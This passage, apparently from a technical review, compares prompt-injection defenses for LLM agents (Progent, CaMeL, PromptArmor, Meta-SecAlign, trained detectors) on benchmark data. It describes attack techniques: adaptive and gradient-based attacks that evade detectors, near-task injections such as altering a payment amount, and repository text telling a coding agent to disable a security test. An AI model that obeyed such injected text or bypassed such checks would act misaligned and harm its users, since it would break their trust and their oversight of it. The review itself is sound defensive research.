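Shi and colleagues left SecAlign out of PromptArmor's main comparison because of its poor utility on AgentDojo. Later results in *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) support that description. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues applied SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B, and the model's utility without an attack fell from 59.8 to 6.2 percent, which is so low that even an ASR of zero would be little evidence of a useful defense.

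The cause lay partly in the training data. SecAlign always put the injected instruction at the end of the input, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after a list of instructions in the system prompt, so the trained model sometimes ignored the request and returned an empty answer.

Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the training injections at the beginning of the data. It also trains on the original model's own answers, whereas SecAlign used answers from an older model. Both changes were necessary, since making only one left utility at 15.5 percent.

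| Llama-3.3-70B on AgentDojo | Utility without an attack | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 59.8% | 43.4% | 14.7% |
| SecAlign | 6.2% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 84.5% | 79.5% | 1.9% |

The increase in utility over the undefended model is unusual. It happened because training also stopped this particular model from repeating tool calls or failing to make them, and the researchers don't know why training had this effect. With Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model, utility fell slightly, from 89.7 to 87.6 percent, and ASR fell from 26.7 to 2.2 percent. PromptArmor's reason for excluding SecAlign therefore doesn't apply to SecAlign's successor.

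Excluding even the original SecAlign was questionable. The PromptArmor comparison included Tool Filter, which removes tools the task doesn't seem to need, even though its utility under attack was only 18.80 percent. Including SecAlign would have meant running the agent on a different model, but readers could have seen the problem for themselves.

### Do the objections to trained models hold?

Shi and colleagues also object that training can weaken a model's general abilities and leave it open to strong attacks. They cite *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025). Three of its six authors also worked on PromptArmor, so it is not an independent judgment of the two approaches.

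Jia and colleagues retested the released StruQ and SecAlign models on a wider range of tasks, because earlier tests had relied mainly on one injected request, to print "Hacked!". The table gives their results on one of two benchmarks, with scores from 0 to 1. The last two columns cover attacks that use the model's internal gradients.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Utility | Hand-written attack | Gradient-based attack | Gradient-based attack adapted to the defense |
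|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.65 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

The objection about general ability holds for both StruQ and SecAlign. When a judging model compared their answers with the original model's, it chose StruQ's 21.60 percent of the time and SecAlign's 36.42 percent. A rate of 50 percent would mean no loss of quality. This loss did not appear in the earlier papers because they compared their models with a much older one.

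The security objection is a less fair argument for PromptArmor. Both defenses stopped most hand-written attacks, and their worst results came from gradient-based attacks, which need access to the model's weights. Shi and colleagues did not test PromptArmor against these attacks because most agents use models whose weights are private. The gradient-based results also come from only 50 cases on this benchmark.

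Still, trained models can fail against simpler attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini to give instructions from developers and users priority over text from tools. Jia and colleagues found that it kept its general abilities, but a hand-written attack scored 0.68 and 0.75 on their two benchmarks. Chen and colleagues report that a gradient-based attack succeeded 47.1 percent of the time against their 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model.

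### Trained detectors

The simplest trained detectors are classifiers. Developers fine-tune a small language model such as DeBERTa on examples of clean and contaminated text to label new text as one or the other. These classifiers need little compute, but they may learn superficial signs of an attack.

In the PromptArmor tests, a DeBERTa classifier from ProtectAI wrongly flagged 28.41 percent of clean results and missed 22.03 percent of contaminated ones. Utility under attack fell to 29.73 percent, less than half that of the undefended agent. Jia and colleagues tested Meta's PromptGuard, a classifier of the same type, and found that it caught every injection but also flagged 84 to 89 percent of clean data. These results support Shi and colleagues' doubts about small classifiers, though they cover only two products.

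*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives a detection model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the text that follows. If the key is missing from the answer, something in the text probably distracted the model. Liu, Jia and colleagues make the model easier to distract, so that even a subtle injection will cause it to omit the key. Their training alternates between finding injections that escape detection and teaching the model to catch them.

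Liu and colleagues report that their detector, DataSentinel, has a false positive rate close to zero and a false negative rate of at most 7 percent against existing attacks. In the PromptArmor tests on AgentDojo, its false positive rate was again low, at 0.10 percent, but it missed 48.78 percent of contaminated results. Three of DataSentinel's five authors also worked on PromptArmor, so unfamiliarity with the detector is unlikely to explain the misses. The original tests used ordinary language tasks such as summarization and spam detection, and DataSentinel may not work as well on the output of an agent's tools.

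### Later tests of PromptArmor

PromptArmor also has transfer problems. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) tested it on three benchmarks in which a model answers a single request without using tools. Qwen3-8B was both the guardrail and the model it protected.

The guardrail flagged only 21 to 32 percent of attacks. It also tended to paraphrase the injected text, so PromptArmor's fuzzy match worked in fewer than 1 percent of the flagged cases. Almost every injection therefore reached the protected model.

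Shah and colleagues calculated PromptArmor's attack success rate (ASR) as if it had blocked every attack it flagged, even when the deletion failed. Even so, ASR fell only from 45.6 to 31.0 percent on one benchmark, from 63.6 to 50.2 percent on another and from 72.0 to 51.8 percent on the third. These figures are the most favorable estimate for PromptArmor, although Shah and colleagues call them an upper bound on ASR.

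The same guardrail model had caught about three-quarters or more of the injections in Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests. One likely reason for the difference is that AgentDojo's attackers try to steal data or money, while many of the newer tests inject harmless requests, such as printing a particular word. These requests contain less evidence of malicious intent for a guardrail to detect. Shah and colleagues' prompt also left out the user's task, so the guardrail could not compare the data with it.

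*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested PromptArmor and two trained detectors with an attack model that learns from its successes and failures. The tests used Qwen3-4B as the protected model and 13 benchmarks covering question answering, document retrieval and long texts.

| Defense | Utility without an attack | ASR, hand-written attack | ASR, learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 85% | 92% |
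| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 25% | 89% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 52% |

PromptArmor preserved utility but gave no measurable protection against the learned attack. DataSentinel stopped more attacks than PromptArmor, the opposite of the result in Shi and colleagues' tests, but reduced the model's utility by about a quarter. Meta-SecAlign's 8-billion-parameter model did little better than PromptArmor. The learned attack succeeded against it on 87 percent of single attempts.

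The attackers' goals in these tests included adding phishing links and advertisements to an answer. Progent doesn't cover such attacks, so a defense like PromptArmor would be especially useful against them. However, neither study tested PromptArmor on agents, and the results with Qwen3-8B don't show how well a leading 2026 model would work as the guardrail.

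## Security, utility and ease of adoption compared

The defenses differ in how much they rely on a model's judgment and how much of an existing agent a developer must change.

| Defense | Where it acts | What a model decides | Guarantee and its assumptions | What the developer changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Tool calls | Which calls the task needs | Permissions cannot grow without approval, if every call passes the checker, the first policy is sound and approvers choose well | Wraps the agent's tools or routes traffic through a proxy |
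| CaMeL | Plan and data flow | How to write the program, and which values to extract from data | Injected text cannot alter the program or break the data policy, if people write good policies and side channels stay closed | Rebuilds the agent around a custom interpreter |
| PromptArmor | Tool results | Whether a result contains an injection, and which words to delete | None | Adds a filter and an extra model call for each result |
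| Trained detectors | Tool results | Whether a result contains an injection | None | Adds a filter and chooses what to do with flagged text |
| Meta-SecAlign | The agent's own model | Which instructions to follow | None | Runs the agent on a retrained model |

### Utility on open-ended tasks

AgentDojo is an easy test for a defense that holds an agent to its first plan. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change plans. Their benchmark, also called AgentDyn, has 60 open-ended tasks and 560 attack cases covering shopping, daily life and GitHub. Every task includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout message telling the agent to fetch a one-time password from the user's inbox. The average task takes 7.1 steps with 33 tools available, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo.

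Li and colleagues tested ten defenses. These are some of the results, with GPT-4o running the agent except in the last two rows:

| Defense | Utility without an attack | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.33% | 55.52% | 37.80% |
| Repeating the user's request | 63.33% | 56.13% | 31.17% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 0.00% | 0.56% | 0.85% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.00% | 20.80% | 27.15% |
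| CaMeL | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Progent | 6.67% | 5.83% | 1.69% |
| DRIFT | 30.00% | 27.09% | 0.83% |
| None (Llama-3.3-70B) | 10.00% | 6.15% | 11.91% |
| Meta-SecAlign (Llama-3.3-70B) | 55.00% | 53.35% | 8.98% |

With Progent, the agent completed 4 of the 60 tasks, down from 32 without a defense. Li and colleagues found that Progent often failed to assign the right permissions when there were many tools to choose from. The errors accumulated over long tasks until Progent blocked almost every useful tool. The result also depended on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent completed 15 tasks under Progent, about half as many as without it.

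Li and colleagues used Progent's official code but don't specify which version. It was probably an early one, because they cite the paper under its original title and mention neither the solver nor the approval of expansions. The solver alone would not have helped, because it can withhold a permission but never supplies a missing one.

CaMeL scores zero on AgentDyn because every task requires a change of plan, which CaMeL's fixed program doesn't allow. The score confirms that limit but doesn't measure how often users would run into it. AgentDojo may be a better guide for a company whose agents mostly pay routine invoices.

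The detectors failed for a different reason. ProtectAI's classifier could not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones, so it stopped nearly every task. PromptGuard 2 did little harm when there was no attack, but during an attack it discarded the whole tool result, not just the injection.

DRIFT did best among the system-level defenses. It makes a plan from the user's request, then uses one model to approve changes to the plan and another to remove suspicious text. Hao Li, the first author of *AgentDyn*, also led the work on DRIFT, so an independent test would be useful.

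Meta-SecAlign had the best balance of security and utility. The undefended Llama model had a low attack success rate (ASR), but it completed too few tasks to be a good baseline. GPT-4o is a better comparison because it completed about as many tasks as Meta-SecAlign, and its ASR was four times as high.

### PromptArmor on the same tasks

PromptArmor is missing from the AgentDyn comparison, although Li and colleagues describe it and say that it preserves an agent's usefulness better than the classifiers do. Zhang and Lu (2026) found otherwise in *ATrust*, which tested PromptArmor on AgentDyn and AgentDojo. With GPT-4o agents on AgentDyn, utility without an attack was 4 percent and the attack success rate was 2 percent. On AgentDojo, utility was 71 percent without an attack, about the same as with no defense, but only 21 percent under attack.

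The AgentDyn result is plausible, because a guardrail that looks for instructions in data will find many that the agent needs. The AgentDojo result is harder to accept, because Shi and colleagues measured more than three times as much utility under attack with GPT-4o as the guardrail. A drop that appears only under attack would fit a filter that discards whole results, as PromptGuard 2 does, but PromptArmor is supposed to delete only the injected words. Zhang and Lu also wrongly describe PromptArmor as enclosing untrusted content in structured blocks. They may have tested a different design, and they were promoting a rival defense.

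Zhang and Lu's rival defense, ATrust, keeps only the parts of each tool result that the task needs and drops the rest, malicious or not. One of their experiments is relevant to PromptArmor's central claim that an off-the-shelf model is good enough. ATrust normally uses a small model trained for the job, and its attack success rate (ASR) on AgentDyn was 3.61 percent with GPT-4o mini running the agent. ASR rose to 23.74 percent when Zhang and Lu replaced the small model with a prompted GPT-4o mini, and to 35.06 percent with the much larger Qwen3-Coder. The experiment suggests that size and general ability don't always make up for specific training, although choosing relevant text is a different job from spotting an injection, and neither replacement is a leading 2026 model.

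### Attackers who adapt

AgentDyn mainly tests utility, and its creators acknowledge that its attacks are weak. Tests that let an attacker observe the defense and try again are more informative about security. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that defenses that score well against fixed attacks can fail against such an attacker.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found the same with agents on AgentDojo. They tested seven defenses, including delimiters, trained detectors and Meta-SecAlign, on two small open-weight models. For each defense, they compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7 to 41.8 percent, and it reached 50 percent against some defenses that had looked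 strong. Part of the increase may come from the choice of cases, since the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had picked as vulnerable.

He et al. argue that these defenses share a weakness because they check whether data resembles an injection, which an attacker can always reword. They recommend checking whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request. Progent's rules come closer to that, but He et al. did not test system-level defenses. They say a fair comparison needs tasks in which both security and utility depend on untrusted data.

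System-level defenses have therefore had little comparable testing. The evidence on how Progent handles adaptive attacks comes mainly from Shi and colleagues' own attacks on the updating model and the weak disguised attack that Narisetty and colleagues tried. Progent's low attack success rate in those tests is encouraging, but it hasn't been tested against the range of attackers that broke the model-level defenses.

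*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) has some relevance here, but it studies a different problem. An automated attacker posed as a user and tried to extract secrets from a system prompt. Every defense that relied on the model eventually failed, while a fixed filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But the filter blocked only exact matches with the system prompt, and the researchers counted only exact matches as leaks, so both would have missed a secret that the model had encoded or spelled out. Most of the authors work at Swept AI, which sells security testing.

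### How well current models resist on their own

How much any of these defenses is needed depends on how easily attackers can fool the newest models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which at least some attacks on every model tested caused harm and hid it from the user. Because some attacks worked across several model families, the organizers called for system-level defenses in addition to better training.

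Standard benchmark attacks now rarely succeed. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tested models available in September 2026, with no added defense in the agent tests. They compared AgentDojo's usual attacks with new ones whose goals stay close to the user's task. The table gives the share of injection points at which at least one of three attempts worked:

| Model on AgentDojo | Usual attacks | Near-task attacks, wrong outcome | Near-task attacks, harmful outcome |
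|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |

The figures in the first column are far below the 40 to 55 percent that Shi and colleagues recorded with undefended GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agents. Li and colleagues suspect that AI companies have trained newer models on the well-known attack templates. But their adaptive attacks also succeeded in only 2.1 to 5.6 percent of cases against GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so memorized wording probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

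The other columns show that a defense that resists crude attacks can evidently still fail against subtle ones. In one banking task, the user asks for a recurring payment of the amount they usually pay for Spotify, which is 50, and the injected text asks for 51. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a near-task attack like this one counts as successful once the agent makes the wrong tool call, while the usual attacks have to change the state of the simulated bank account.

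Gong and colleagues tested neither Progent nor PromptArmor, and both defenses could struggle with the Spotify case. Progent would need a rule fixing the amount at 50, but the model that updates its rules would have to get that number from the same list of transactions that contains the injection. PromptArmor's guardrail would have to flag a request that fits the user's task. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports a similar trend outside the laboratory, where the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which an attacker deceives a person into helping.

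### What adoption requires

PromptArmor is the easiest of the defenses to add because nobody has to write rules or approve anything. A trained detector can be added at the same point and costs less to run, but AgentDyn shows that such detectors can block a lot of legitimate work.

Progent can run as a library or as a proxy. In library mode, a developer adds a few lines of code to the agent. Shi and colleagues built a component for LangChain and a wrapper for OpenAI's Agents SDK, two popular toolkits for building agents. In proxy mode, a user routes the agent's connections to the model and the tool servers through Progent. Shi and colleagues tested this mode on OpenHands, a ready-made agent. The attack success rate was around 1 percent in both modes.

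The proxy is more convenient than library mode but protects less. It checks only calls that leave the agent for an outside tool server, so built-in tools can bypass it. If a coding agent runs shell commands through a built-in tool, for example, the proxy would miss some of the agent's most dangerous actions. Library mode also covers built-in tools.

A company using Progent also has to decide how to handle requests for more permissions. It can approve them all, reject them all, set different rules for different tools or ask a person. Automatic rejection was the safest of the automatic settings on AgentDojo, where few tasks need new permissions midway. With that setting, though, an agent following Alice's to-do list would get stuck as soon as it had read the list, because it would need new permissions to continue.

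Meta-SecAlign needs no new software around the agent, but the developer has to replace the current model with a retrained one. A company that uses a proprietary model through an online service usually can't retrain it and has to rely on the provider. CaMeL takes the most work because the developer has to rebuild the agent.

Industry advice divides the work along similar lines. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, expects model developers to keep working on resistance to injection. Its *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) recommends different measures for the companies that deploy agents, including least privilege, monitoring and sandboxing (running the agent in a sealed-off environment).

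OpenAI's August 2026 guide, *Agent security in the enterprise*, likewise tells companies to limit an agent's authority to the task at hand and to keep untrusted content from authorizing important actions on its own. It recommends that sensitive actions require a new grant of permission "rather than silently expanding reach", which is close to the idea behind monotonic confinement. In one example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and text in the code repository tells the agent to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. The guide calls instructions to the model a weak defense and relies on repository rules that block both changes. The agent can propose a fix but cannot merge it.

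Another of the guide's examples is harder for Progent: an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be permitted, but the renewal commits the company to a new contract. A rule about tool names and arguments would let the payment through unless renewals used a separate tool or were recognizable in some other way. OpenAI recommends independent approval for such commitments. The guide is advice to companies, so it doesn't show how many of them work this way.

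### Combining defenses

The defenses fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use several together. Progent can block a harmful tool call that a filter or a resistant model has let through, and a filter can remove a phishing link that Progent would not block.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with two models that already resisted injection well. GPT-4o wrote the policies, and Progent approved all expansions automatically.

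| Agent's model | ASR without Progent | ASR with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

On the 589 AgentDojo cases they kept, those rates mean that Progent cut successful attacks from about 40 to 3 with Claude and from about 28 to 2 with Meta-SecAlign, stopping more than 90% of the attacks that the models had missed. This is good evidence for combining system-level and model-level defenses, at least against AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

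Combining two defenses helps less when both miss the same attack, as they might with the Spotify payment. It can also add up their mistakes. If PromptArmor deletes Alice's list, the task fails even with a perfect Progent policy. These experiments did not test Progent and PromptArmor together.

### Letting plans change safely

In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) take three positions on how system-level defenses should develop. Most of the researchers work at the chip company NVIDIA, and one, Chaowei Xiao, also co-wrote *AgentDyn*.

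Agents need to change their plans and permissions as they work. Even without an attacker, a missing file or an outdated tool can break a fixed plan like CaMeL's. When an agent is fixing a bug, nobody can list every file it will need in advance.

Second, they argue that models have to make some security decisions because fixed rules can't capture every situation. But a model making these decisions should see only a small amount of structured information, such as a proposed change to the rules, and never the raw text of an email or web page. This gives an attacker fewer ways to manipulate the model. It also gives researchers who train models a narrower problem than resisting every possible injection.

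Third, some cases need a person to decide. If a user asks for a summary of "urgent" emails, only the user knows which ones count. Even a careful person might be fooled by a web page that recommends installing a relevant-looking package, so that decision may belong to the user or to company policy.

Xiang and colleagues fault Progent for giving unrestricted tool results to the model that updates its policies, which an adaptive attacker could exploit. Villa and colleagues raised much the same objection. The solver check in the revised version partly addresses it, but a deployment that automatically approves every policy expansion remains open to the attack.

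Replacing the human approver with an isolated model, as the second position suggests, would spare users the interruptions, but Alice's to-do list shows why this is difficult. The model would receive Alice's request to follow the list and the agent's requests to post to Slack and email a stranger. It could not determine which of the two actions Alice asked for without reading the list, but reading the list would expose it to anything an attacker may have written there.
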